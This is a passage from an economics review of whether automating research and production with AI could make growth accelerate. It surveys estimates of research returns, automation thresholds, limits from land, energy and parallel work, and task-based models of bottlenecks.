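The correction also matters for AI, because a company can run more copies of an AI model without accepting worse ones, whereas a growing human profession has to take on less able people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point in arguing that λ would be closer to 1 for AI researchers than for people. If 0.6 is the right figure for AI researchers, and an economy automates only research with α still at 0.4, the sum α + λ/β is 1.0. This is exactly at the threshold, compared with 0.72 under the US estimate of 0.32. If production is automated as well, the sum is 1.55 instead of 1.27. However,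 the correction infers ability from earnings, which also depend on other things, so the 0.6 figure relies more on modelling assumptions than the 0.32 figure does.

### Estimates for AI software

Estimates for software usually measure technology by algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing a program needs to reach a given level of performance.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates returns of 0.83 for computer chess. Chess is convenient to study because engines constantly play each other, which makes progress easy to measure, and the volunteers who develop the leading open-source engine keep public records of the changes they test. But chess is a narrow problem, and there is no particular reason to expect its returns to match those of AI research.

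*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) compares the speed of progress in several areas of software with the growth of research inputs, and estimates returns of 1 to 4. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses data on computer vision and takes 1.2 as its central value. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates returns in three areas of AI research, measuring research effort by the number of authors who published in each area. Its central values are above 1, but Ho and Whitfill describe the data as shakier than most people realise.

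Two late-2026 estimates of the returns to research are close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They estimated from growth in staff and in computing power for experiments that research effort also triples, so the ratio of the two growth rates is 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focused on the efficiency of running trained models, because this determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. This efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the staff of leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

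| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several areas of software | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI models | 1 | none |
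| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Nearly all of the ranges include 1, the threshold above which software research could accelerate without more chips, but the ranges are of different kinds and several of the estimates share data. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with varied inputs and found returns above 1 in 56 percent of them, though he warns against reading such shares as probabilities.

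Much of the disagreement is about how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of a 3-fold, a 3.5-fold and a 10-fold improvement a year. A fourth study, of the initial training of models, found that efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If research effort triples each year, these rates imply returns from 0.37 to 2.1. Tadepalli found that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove more of the uncertainty about a software-driven acceleration than knowing all the other inputs to his model combined.

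Measures of research effort are not much better. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that counting authors mismeasures effort if ideas come from neighbouring fields where research grows at a different rate. Employee numbers include people who do no research. AI companies also now use AI in their own research, and nobody outside them knows how much they spend on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, effort has lately grown much faster than staff numbers, and returns are lower than estimates based on staff numbers would imply.

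A more serious problem is that computing power grew over the same period. Some algorithms, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models, help large models far more than small ones. Part of the measured progress may therefore have depended on companies building larger models, and would slow if they stopped. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power. If so, they might look for different methods when computing power is fixed, though nobody knows how many exist.

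Software research requires computing power for experiments as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of training leading models. Suppose it also accounts for a third of research effort, with computing making up the rest, and that 1 percent more of both would eventually raise efficiency by 1 percent. Then 1 percent more researchers, with no more computing power, would eventually raise efficiency by only a third of a percent. Even if AI replaced every software researcher, the feedback loop would be far too weak to accelerate by itself, unless better software also reduced the computing power needed for experiments.

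Other omissions tend to make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the initial training of a model, not the later training or the tools that make it more useful. They also treat an improvement in AI's ability as if it were only an increase in the number of AI researchers. A very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one excellent researcher can, in which case an improvement in ability is worth more than the same percentage increase in numbers. On balance, the evidence does not show whether returns to software research are above or below 1.

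### How much automation crosses the threshold

The software estimate decides less than it might seem to, because chips and general technology can improve at the same time. In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, the condition for hyperbolic growth with three technologies is

f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

where f is the automated share and r the returns in software (S), chips (H) and general technology (A). With returns of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general technology, and α at 0.4, the left-hand side is

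f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A

Automating chip research alone crosses the threshold when 5f exceeds 1, so the automated share must exceed 20 percent. If software and chip research are automated equally, 6f must exceed 1, which takes about 17 percent. Automating all software research alone gives exactly 1, so the result depends on which software estimate is right. With an estimate of 1.89, automating 53 percent of software research would be enough. With an estimate of 0.83, even full automation would fall short, but also automating 3.4 percent of chip research would bring the total to 1.

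Automating the same share f of all research requires 15 percent, since 6.53f must exceed 1. If machines also take over the share f of people's work in production, the threshold is lower, for two reasons. Better software and chips now raise output directly, and α rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6f. Together, these changes divide every term by 1 − f:

6.53 f / (1 − f) > 1

This holds when f exceeds 1/7.53, or about 13 percent.

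The table shows how these thresholds change if returns in chips or software are only half as large.

| Returns to research | Software research only | Chip research only | Software and chip research | All research and production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software 1, chips 5 | 100% | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| Software 1, chips 2.5 | 100% | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Software 0.5, chips 5 | Not reached | 20% | 18% | 14% |
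| Software 0.5, chips 2.5 | Not reached | 40% | 33% | 22% |

Halving the estimated returns to software research hardly matters unless software is the only automated field. Halving the estimate for chips matters much more, though the threshold when automation spans all fields is still only 20 percent of work. If chips could not improve at all, that threshold would be 39 percent. Using Ekerdt and Wu's higher returns for general technology barely changes the totals, because general technology contributes so little compared with chips.

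These low numbers are also a reason for suspicion. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and Chan and colleagues cite this as a feedback loop in an earlier technology. If computers had accounted for a fifth of the effort in chip research, the condition would have held without any AI. Yet progress in chips stayed roughly steady while research effort grew. The computers' share may always have been smaller than a fifth, or research tasks may be complements, in which case the work left to engineers held back progress more than the model allows.

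Crossing the threshold also does not mean that growth will accelerate quickly. In the hyperbolic equation, an economy that begins at 3 percent growth with c at 1.01 takes more than 3,000 years to reach infinity. Better chips also take years to reach customers because companies have to build factories and production lines, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately. An economy that automated 20 percent of chip research would therefore not see explosive growth soon, even if every number in the table were right.

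### What history cannot separate

The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, but the individual values of λ and β determine how quickly. It is hard to estimate the individual values from historical data. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, a λ of 1 with a β of 3 fits the data exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.5. To distinguish between such pairs, economists would need to observe the effects of a sudden change in research effort, and large sudden changes are rare.

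Chan and colleagues used the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how long progress would take to become ten times faster once AI did all the research. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

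But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Keeping the ratio at 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, and lowering λ to 0.5 lengthens them to nearly four years. All three versions have the same returns to research and predict acceleration.

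Spillovers between fields also complicate these estimates. Chip makers benefited from better lasers, chemicals and software from other industries, but the estimate of 5 is calculated as if semiconductor research produced all of the improvement. Automating chip research alone would not speed up those other contributions, so 20 percent is probably too low a threshold for chips alone. The 13 percent threshold is less affected, because if every field advances faster, chip makers also get more help from the others. The US figure has a similar problem because American firms use ideas from all over the world, while Bloom and colleagues counted only American research. If foreign research grew faster than American research, the true returns are lower than 0.32.

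Automation would also raise research effort far beyond the range of the data. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs as much computing power as current models do. Going from thousands to millions is roughly a thousandfold increase, which would initially make progress 1,000 times faster if λ is 1, 32 times faster if λ is 0.5, and 8 times faster if λ is 0.3. Nobody has observed an increase this large in any field, and λ may not stay constant throughout it.

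### How much research can happen at once

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that λ cannot stay constant as research effort grows indefinitely. The replication argument fails in research because a second laboratory that repeats the first one's work discovers nothing new. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

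Even with λ below 1, the standard equation implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell gives the counterexample of doubling a robot factory's productivity, which no number of today's engineers could do in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

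AI research faces the same limits. Some of the calculations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work. AI systems should be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. After that, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once would grow only as the methods for organising them improve. He gives Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents as one example of such a method.

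In his model, effective research effort is whichever is smaller, the available effort or the amount that current methods can use. This leads to three cases once research is automated:

- If the methods improve at least as fast as research effort grows, they never become the limit, and the usual condition applies.
- If they improve more slowly than effort grows but still outpace technology's advance, growth becomes explosive, but later.
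- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but it does not keep rising.

The historical estimates can still rule out acceleration in Trammell's model. If returns are below 1, meaning that software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, automated software research on a fixed stock of chips will not accelerate in this model either. If returns are above 1, acceleration is possible but no longer certain.

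Limits on parallel work matter less the further an economy is above the threshold for acceleration. Suppose that every 1 percent rise in available effort raises usable effort by u percent, with u below 1. This weakens the feedback just as automating only a fraction u of the research would. If software improves alone and its returns are 1.07, acceleration requires u to be at least 0.93, which leaves almost no room for coordination problems. If AI does all software and chip research, with returns of 1 and 5, u must be at least 0.17. Limits on parallel work are therefore a much stronger objection to an acceleration driven by software alone than to one that includes chips, although they would slow both.

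Trammell does not claim that the limits will prevent an acceleration, and he lists ways in which automation could speed up research without adding researchers. Each AI system could become a better researcher over time, and AI researchers will presumably not leave to found rival companies. They might also come to think in more varied ways than a human team, though at present they are much less varied because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This counts against assuming that λ is close to 1 for AI researchers merely because every copy is equally able.

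He proposes an experiment to measure the limits. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and record how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The fixed time helps separate the effect of crowding from the slowdown that occurs in long projects as the easier improvements run out. The results would show at what size a group begins to duplicate its own work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that size can grow, which researchers cannot learn from historical data on human researchers.

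## Estimates of returns to scale in production, with land and energy fixed

If machines could do every job, the replication argument would put α at one minus the share of fixed factors. To check this, economists need to know whether doubling every input doubles output, and how much output depends on inputs that nobody can produce, such as land. Even rough answers are useful, because the threshold for accelerating growth is an α of about 0.68.

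### Estimates for firms and industries

Most estimates of returns to scale are close to one. In *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production*, Basu and Fernald (1997) compared changes in output with changes in inputs for broad industries such as chemicals from 1959 to 1989, and found roughly constant returns in a typical American industry. Their estimates rise when they combine industries into larger groups. They attribute the rise to shifts between industries rather than to increasing returns across the whole economy. In a boom, makers of durable goods expand more than other firms, and extra inputs produce more in durable goods than elsewhere.

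Strongly decreasing returns are also hard to reconcile with company profits. If a firm's costs rise steeply with output and it charges at least the cost of its last unit, it earns a large profit on the earlier units. Basu and Fernald point out that American firms earned only small profits once the cost of capital was deducted.

Newer studies use data on individual firms. *Firms' returns to scale* (Bundesbank, 2025) covers almost all sectors in five euro-area countries from 2008 to 2018. Most industries have constant returns, and the apparent cases of decreasing returns largely disappear when the estimates allow for imperfect competition. Increasing returns are most common in manufacturing, transport and information technology, and in industries that use a lot of software, data and research. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies*, which uses firm data from thirteen countries, finds higher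 returns to scale in larger firms.

Kariel and Savagar (2024), in *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity*, found that returns to scale in Britain rose between 1997 and 2021. They used data on about 50,000 firms a year, which produce two-thirds of the economy's value added. Productivity has nonetheless stagnated since 2007, which they attribute to higher markups that keep weak firms in business and lead strong ones to produce less than they could. They calculate that productivity would have been about 20 percent higher without the rise in markups. Of the American studies they survey, one found that returns fell between 1982 and 2007, and another found that returns rose among listed companies.

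Small departures from constant returns matter more for an economy than for a firm, because firms buy materials from each other. Suppose materials are half of every firm's costs and each firm has returns of 0.95. If the economy doubles its machines and workers, each firm's output slightly less than doubles. Firms therefore have less than double the materials to work with, which reduces their output further. Returns for the economy are then about 0.90. For the economy's returns to be as low as 0.68, firms would need returns of about 0.81, well below what these studies find for a typical industry.

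Larger economies could also gain from more specialisation, and estimates for single firms miss this gain. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell says economists generally expect these gains to run out once an economy is about the size of a small country. One reason is that trade between similar countries, such as the United States and Canada, adds only a few percent to output. Trammell suspects that the gains continue beyond that size but take time to appear, because people have to invent new specialisms before a larger population can fill them.

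AI might add to these gains if one large system can do more than two systems half its size can do together. Trammell compares this to professions in which someone who works 80 hours a week earns more than twice as much as someone who works 40, because it helps for one person to know the whole project. But he expects this benefit to be smaller than the benefit of having more workers.

### One training run, many copies

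A trained AI model is nonrival, like the disk-drive design in Romer's example. A company pays for training once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI a source of increasing returns that human workers lack, because each person must be trained separately. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen.

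Epoch AI's argument starts from two assumptions. Let T be the computing used to train a model and I the computing used to run it. For a given model, doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. Developers can also trade one kind of computing for the other. If they cut training by a factor of x, they can get the same output by raising running computing by a factor of x^m, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts. Together, these assumptions imply

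output ∝ I × T^m

Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that m is around 1, though this is very uncertain. If m is 1, a company that uses 10^26 operations to train its model and another 10^26 to run it could double its output by running twice as many copies. Doubling the training as well would double output again, so twice the computing would produce four times the output.

Epoch AI applies this to an economy made up only of chips that make more chips. Half of the chips train models, the other half run them, and m is 1. The stock of chips starts out growing at 50 percent per period, and the solution reaches infinity after 3.1 periods. Growth is hyperbolic even though, in the exact solution, training eventually rises by only 41 percent each time the stock of chips doubles, because training accumulates over time and lags behind the chips. Epoch AI says informally that training also doubles.

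This calculation leaves out the effect of higher output on prices. If AI companies produce four times as much, they have to charge less to sell it all. If the price halves, revenue only doubles, and returns measured in money are constant. With m at 1, revenue more than doubles only if a 1 percent price cut raises sales by more than 2 percent.

For the economy as a whole, the effect depends on how much of production uses AI computing. If a is the exponent on AI computing in production and land has an exponent of 0.05, then

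α = 0.95 + a × m

If a is 0.2 and m is 1, α is 1.15, and growth would be hyperbolic even without automated research. Any value of a above 0.05 would offset the fixed supply of land.

However, the trade-off between training and running has been observed over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI notes that the ratio of training to running computation can stay within fixed limits while both grow, so the argument does not require an unlimited trade-off. But it still depends on further training making models better, and those gains must end at some point because producing a word takes at least some computation. If training stopped helping after a thousandfold increase, which is only about ten doublings, α would fall back to 0.95.

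### The share of income that goes to natural resources

A firm can double its land by buying its neighbour's, but the world's supply of land is fixed. Estimates of returns to scale for firms and industries are therefore of little use for judging how much fixed factors would limit a world economy where machines do the work. Economists can estimate that limit from the share of income that goes to the owners of natural resources. In competitive markets, this share equals the exponent on resources in the production function, just as capital's share equals the exponent on capital.

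Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, use this share to ask whether a larger population would make people richer or poorer. More people have to share the same natural resources, but they also have more ideas. Eden and Kuruc do not compare real populations of different sizes. They build a model of the world economy and take its numbers from other research. If φ is the resource share, then the effect of 1 percent more people on long-run income per person is

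(λ/β − φ) / (1 − capital's share)

Eden and Kuruc use returns to research of 0.2 to 0.5, a resource share of income of 2 to 8 percent and a capital share of 30 to 40 percent. With these values, a 1 percent larger population eventually raises income per person by 0.17 to 0.8 percent, so doubling the population would eventually raise it by about 13 to 74 percent. Without new ideas, doubling the population would lower income per person by about 3 percent, if the resource share is 3 percent, as it was in 2019.

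More people would raise income per person only if λ/β exceeds φ. This is the same as the condition for accelerating growth, α + λ/β > 1, in an economy where machines replace labour and α is 1 − φ. So if more people would raise income per person, fully automated growth would also accelerate, provided AI researchers have the same returns as human ones.

The resource share has been below 5 percent since 1970, with no clear trend, but it covers only fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. It leaves out the land under homes, offices and factories, which is also fixed and can be expensive. If urban land added another 5 percentage points, α would be about 0.90 instead of 0.95, still far above 0.68.

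The resource share has a much larger effect on growth if research is not automated. Output then grows at 1/(1−α) times the rate of technological progress, where α is capital's share. Trammell and Korinek compare today's economy with an automated one. Capital's share is about one third today, which gives a multiplier of 1.5. In the automated economy resources receive 5 percent and the multiplier is 20. It would be 33 if resources received 3 percent, and 10 if they received 10 percent. In each case growth settles at a constant rate, and it keeps accelerating only if research speeds up too.

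A fixed factor with a small share slows growth very gradually. Suppose the stock of machines is growing by 30 percent a year after depreciation of 5 percent, technology is fixed, and fixed resources have a share of 5 percent. Once the stock has grown a thousandfold, each machine produces 29 percent less, and the stock still grows by about 20 percent a year.

If machines and workers are interchangeable, output on the steady path could grow by 20 percent a year while wages did not grow at all. Wages would depend on how much each additional machine produces, and better technology raises that amount just enough to offset the effect of having less land per machine.

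### If resources are complements

All of this assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and other inputs, which keeps the resource share constant. If the elasticity is below one, the resource share rises towards 100 percent as resources become scarcer relative to machines. The table starts from a resource share of 5 percent and holds technology and the supply of resources fixed. Each cell gives output relative to today, with the resource share in brackets.

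| Machines and labour relative to today | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.9 (5%) | 8.6 (9%) | 6.9 (34%) |
| 100 times | 79 (5%) | 66 (14%) | 17 (84%) |
| 1,000 times | 708 (5%) | 435 (23%) | 20 (98%) |
| Highest possible output | No limit | 160,000 | 20 |

A rising resource share lowers α, and once the share passes 32 percent, automated research no longer makes growth accelerate. The share reaches that level after machines and labour grow ninefold if the elasticity is 0.5, or more than 6,000-fold if it is 0.8. When resources receive nearly all income, output can grow only as fast as people find more resources or learn to use less of them per unit of output.

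Eden and Kuruc infer that the long-run elasticity of substitution between natural resources and other inputs is about one. Since 1970, the world's capital and labour have grown much faster than its use of farmland, fresh water, timber and fossil fuels. If resources were strong complements, their share of income should have risen, but it has not. Eden and Kuruc acknowledge that the data cannot rule out complements, and that resource-saving technology could also have kept the share flat.

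The evidence on energy supports this second explanation. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) studies fossil fuel use in the United States since 1949. When fuel prices rise, spending on fuel rises almost in proportion, because firms can hardly reduce their use of it within a year (the elasticity of substitution is close to zero). Over longer periods, firms develop products and methods that need less fuel. Energy-saving technology barely improved for decades until oil prices jumped in the 1970s, when it began to improve quickly.

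Hassler and colleagues estimate that fossil energy's share of income will eventually settle at about 7 percent, with consumption growing by 1.9 percent a year. Without research into saving energy, the share would rise to 100 percent. Total research is fixed in their model, so work on saving energy slows other progress. They found a similar pattern for the world in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), with low substitution in the short run and much more in the long run.

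Energy-saving technology might not keep up with growth in an automated economy. It developed over decades after the oil shocks, but would have to improve as much within a few years in an economy growing by 30 percent a year. Automated research could speed up energy saving, but new methods save energy only after firms have replaced their old equipment. If energy saving fell behind, growth would depend on producing more energy.

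### How much sunlight, land and metal there is

Energy is not yet a fixed factor, because an economy can spend output on solar panels and power stations. Only the sunlight is fixed, and Trammell and Korinek put world energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the ground.

Minerals limit production less than names like "rare-earth metals" suggest. These metals, which many electronic devices need, occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people could keep extracting them with enough energy. An economy also does not use up metals as it does fuel. Eden and Kuruc give the example of lithium, which people can recycle from old products into more valuable ones. The total amount of a metal still limits how much can be in use at one time.

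According to Erdil and Besiroglu, people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even at today's density, the habitable land has room for about 67 times as much building as there is now.

These ratios look large, but fast growth uses them up quickly. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long energy use could keep growing before it reached various physical limits. If energy use grows at a rate r and can increase by a factor of N, the time left is

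ln(N) / r

World energy use is 633 exajoules a year, and about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight reach the planet, including the part that air and clouds reflect. N is therefore about 8,600. Nachtrieb and Smith warn that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 percent a year to 15 percent, which would cut the time until energy use equals incoming sunlight from about 300 years to 60. The faster rate is for data centres, and AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so total energy use would take much longer to start growing that fast.

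Waste heat could be a problem earlier. Fusion or fossil fuels would add heat that the Earth has to radiate into space. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when this heat would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water, but much less warming would matter too. By the same physics, using 60 times as much energy as today, from sources other than the sun, would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C before any climate feedbacks.

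The table applies their formula to several limits, assuming that resource use grows as fast as output. The row for solar panels is based on panels that cover a tenth of the planet and convert a fifth of the light that falls on them.

| Limit | Room for growth | Years at 3% | Years at 15% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C of warming from waste heat | 60 times | 136 | 27 | 14 |
| Building on all habitable land | 67 times | 140 | 28 | 14 |
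| Solar panels on a tenth of the planet | 100 times | 154 | 31 | 15 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 times | 302 | 60 | 30 |

Using energy and land more efficiently would extend these times. But because growth is exponential, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would add only about eight years at 30 percent growth.

### Whether the limits come early enough to matter

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually stop growth, and ask whether this would happen before growth became explosive. They first make a rough estimate from a single historical case. After farming began, growth became about 30 times faster before slow population growth stopped the acceleration. If a new bottleneck appears about once in every thirtyfold acceleration, the chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold is 40 percent.

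They then lower the estimate because output has room to grow about a hundredfold and α seems to be well above 0.68. They conclude that fixed factors are "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. Part of their evidence on α comes from Basu and Fernald and from Kariel and Savagar, whose estimates describe industries and firms that can buy land and energy from others. The low resource share is better evidence, though it would no longer be a good guide if resources turned out to be complements.

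The conclusion also depends on a fast transition. Erdil and Besiroglu say that a hundredfold expansion would permit explosive growth if the move to full automation took 20 years or less. A slower acceleration could use up that hundredfold expansion before growth became explosive. On the hyperbolic path that starts at 5 percent growth with c at 1.2, output has to rise almost 7,800-fold before growth reaches 30 percent. When output has risen a hundredfold, growth is still below 13 percent. An economy on this path would run short of land or energy first, unless it learned to use far less of them per unit of output.

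Other researchers expect scarce inputs to matter much sooner, because some of them are slow to expand even when there is plenty of room. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) lists land in good locations, energy connections and specialised computing capacity. In its model, automation makes some goods cheaper, and the effect on scarce inputs depends on how much more of those goods people buy. If the price of a good halves and people buy less than twice as much, they spend less on it and have more money to bid for land, so rents rise. If they buy more than twice as much, they spend more on it and rents fall. Cheaper machine-made goods could therefore raise landowners' share of income, even if factories need no more land.

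Slow construction could also limit growth. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI investment and automation, includes a cost for expanding quickly but does not fully capture other obstacles to building more computing capacity. Erdil and Besiroglu think physical capital could expand fast enough, since China's economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent. Explosive growth would need twice that 15 percent, or 30 percent a year, with AI helping to do the building. Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years allows for construction but assumes builders can get sites and permits as soon as they need them.

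## Tasks that still need people: models and measurements

If machines did every job, land and energy would eventually limit the economy. As long as some jobs need people, a shortage of workers is likely to limit it sooner. Even if machines produced nearly everything in enormous quantities, total output could still depend on the few kinds of work that need a person. Economists disagree about how much this would slow growth, mainly because they make different assumptions about how well one kind of work can substitute for another and how fast machines will take over the remaining jobs.

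### How the task model works

Economists usually analyse partial automation with a task model, an approach Joseph Zeira began in 1998. The model divides production into tasks. To sell phones, for example, a company has to design them, manufacture them, market them and serve its customers. A machine or a person can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are complements, since marketing is no use without a phone to sell.

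Let Y_i be the output of task i, and let ε (epsilon) be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If all tasks are equally important, total output is

Y = (average of Y_i^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

When ε is below one, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, and raising a Y_i that is already large hardly changes the average. So total output depends mostly on the tasks with the least output, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

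### An economy with 90 percent of tasks automated

With ε at one half, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (average of 1/Y_i)

Suppose people do every task at first, with the same number of workers on each, and set the output of each task to 1. Total output is also 1. Machines then take over 90 percent of the tasks and produce unlimited amounts, so 1/Y_i falls to zero for those tasks. The other 10 percent still have an output of 1 each. The average of 1/Y_i is now 0.1, so total output is 10.

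In this calculation, the people whose tasks machines took over produce nothing more. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers and an output of 10. The average of 1/Y_i is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and total output is 100. For any automated share f, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−f))^(ε/(1−ε)) if workers stay where they are

(1/(1−f))^(1/(1−ε)) if they move

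After this rise, better machines add nothing, because the output of the automated tasks is already unlimited. Output per worker then grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. The rise could still be very fast. A hundredfold increase over 17 years is growth of 31 percent a year, and over 50 years it is about 10 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu list a rapid rise of this kind as one of three possible causes of explosive growth.

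Several assumptions exaggerate the increase. If machines produced ten times as much as workers had in each automated task, rather than an unlimited amount, output would rise tenfold if the workers moved to the remaining tasks and only about fivefold if they stayed. The hundredfold figure also depends on every former accountant and driver being as good at the remaining work as the people already doing it. With unlimited machine output but an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5, output would rise 27-fold if the workers moved and 2.7-fold if they stayed.

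The example also starts with no automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in American private business in 2023, when capital received 42 percent of income. Suppose machines go from 81 to 90 percent of tasks and their output becomes unlimited. With an elasticity of one half, and if the tasks people now do all cost about the same, total output rises 3.3-fold if displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks and 6.2-fold if they do.

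The gain from automation depends more on how much the economy spends on the automated tasks than on how many there are. If s is the share of spending on the tasks that machines come to do without limit, and workers don't switch tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε)). Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2 percent if the elasticity ε is one half and by 0.9 percent if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay by Charles Jones in which cognitive work is half of all inputs and the gain is 19 percent. The formula gives that gain for an elasticity of 0.2.

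These small gains depend on former office workers doing no other work. If they all moved into physical work and doubled the labour available for it, the gain in Jones and Tonetti's example would be 48 percent. That is still modest for an economy with unlimited thinking at no cost, and it assumes that none of this thinking is used to invent machines for the physical tasks.

### Growth as a race between automation and bottlenecks

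Real automation is gradual, and the formula for workers who move shows what a steady pace of it does to growth. Let p be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If machines' output keeps up with the rest of the economy,

growth of output per worker = p/(1−ε) + growth of people's own productivity

With an elasticity of 0.3 and p at 1.7 percent, automation adds 2.4 percent a year. Growth stays at that rate even as the automated share approaches 100 percent, because each year's automation lets people concentrate on a smaller set of tasks.

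This could explain why growth has been steady and the labour share fairly constant despite a long history of automation. Automating a task shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. As machines then get better at the task, it becomes cheaper, and total spending on it falls because tasks are complements. Aghion and colleagues show that these two effects can balance, so capital's share of income stays well below 100 percent even when nearly all tasks are automated.

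Growth accelerates if p, the annual rate at which the remaining tasks are automated, rises. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires p to be about 18 percent, which halves the remaining tasks every 3.8 years. If p is 1.7 percent, they halve every 41 years.

### Seventy years of automation in the United States

The 1.7 percent figure is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for US private business from 1950 to 2023. Government statistics provided output, capital, labour and income shares, but not how many tasks machines did. To estimate that, the two economists asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do. For points about ten years apart, the tool then judged how far each task was automated. By this measure, the automated share in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent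 in 2023.

A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper. The two then cost almost the same, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. Multiplying this by capital's average share of income, 35 percent, gives a contribution of about 1.3 percentage points a year, slightly more than total productivity growth of 1.2 percent. All other sources together, including people getting better at their own tasks, contributed zero or slightly less.

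That last result is less surprising given that the official productivity figures already exclude the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti suggest imagining a college graduate who has to write an essay or invert a matrix without a computer. Today's graduate would probably do little better than one from 1950.

They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvement would hardly have mattered. Productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. They also calculated the effect of stopping new automation in single industries in 1987. Productivity growth would have been 57 percent lower in motor vehicles, 50 percent lower in retail and 20 percent lower in computers.

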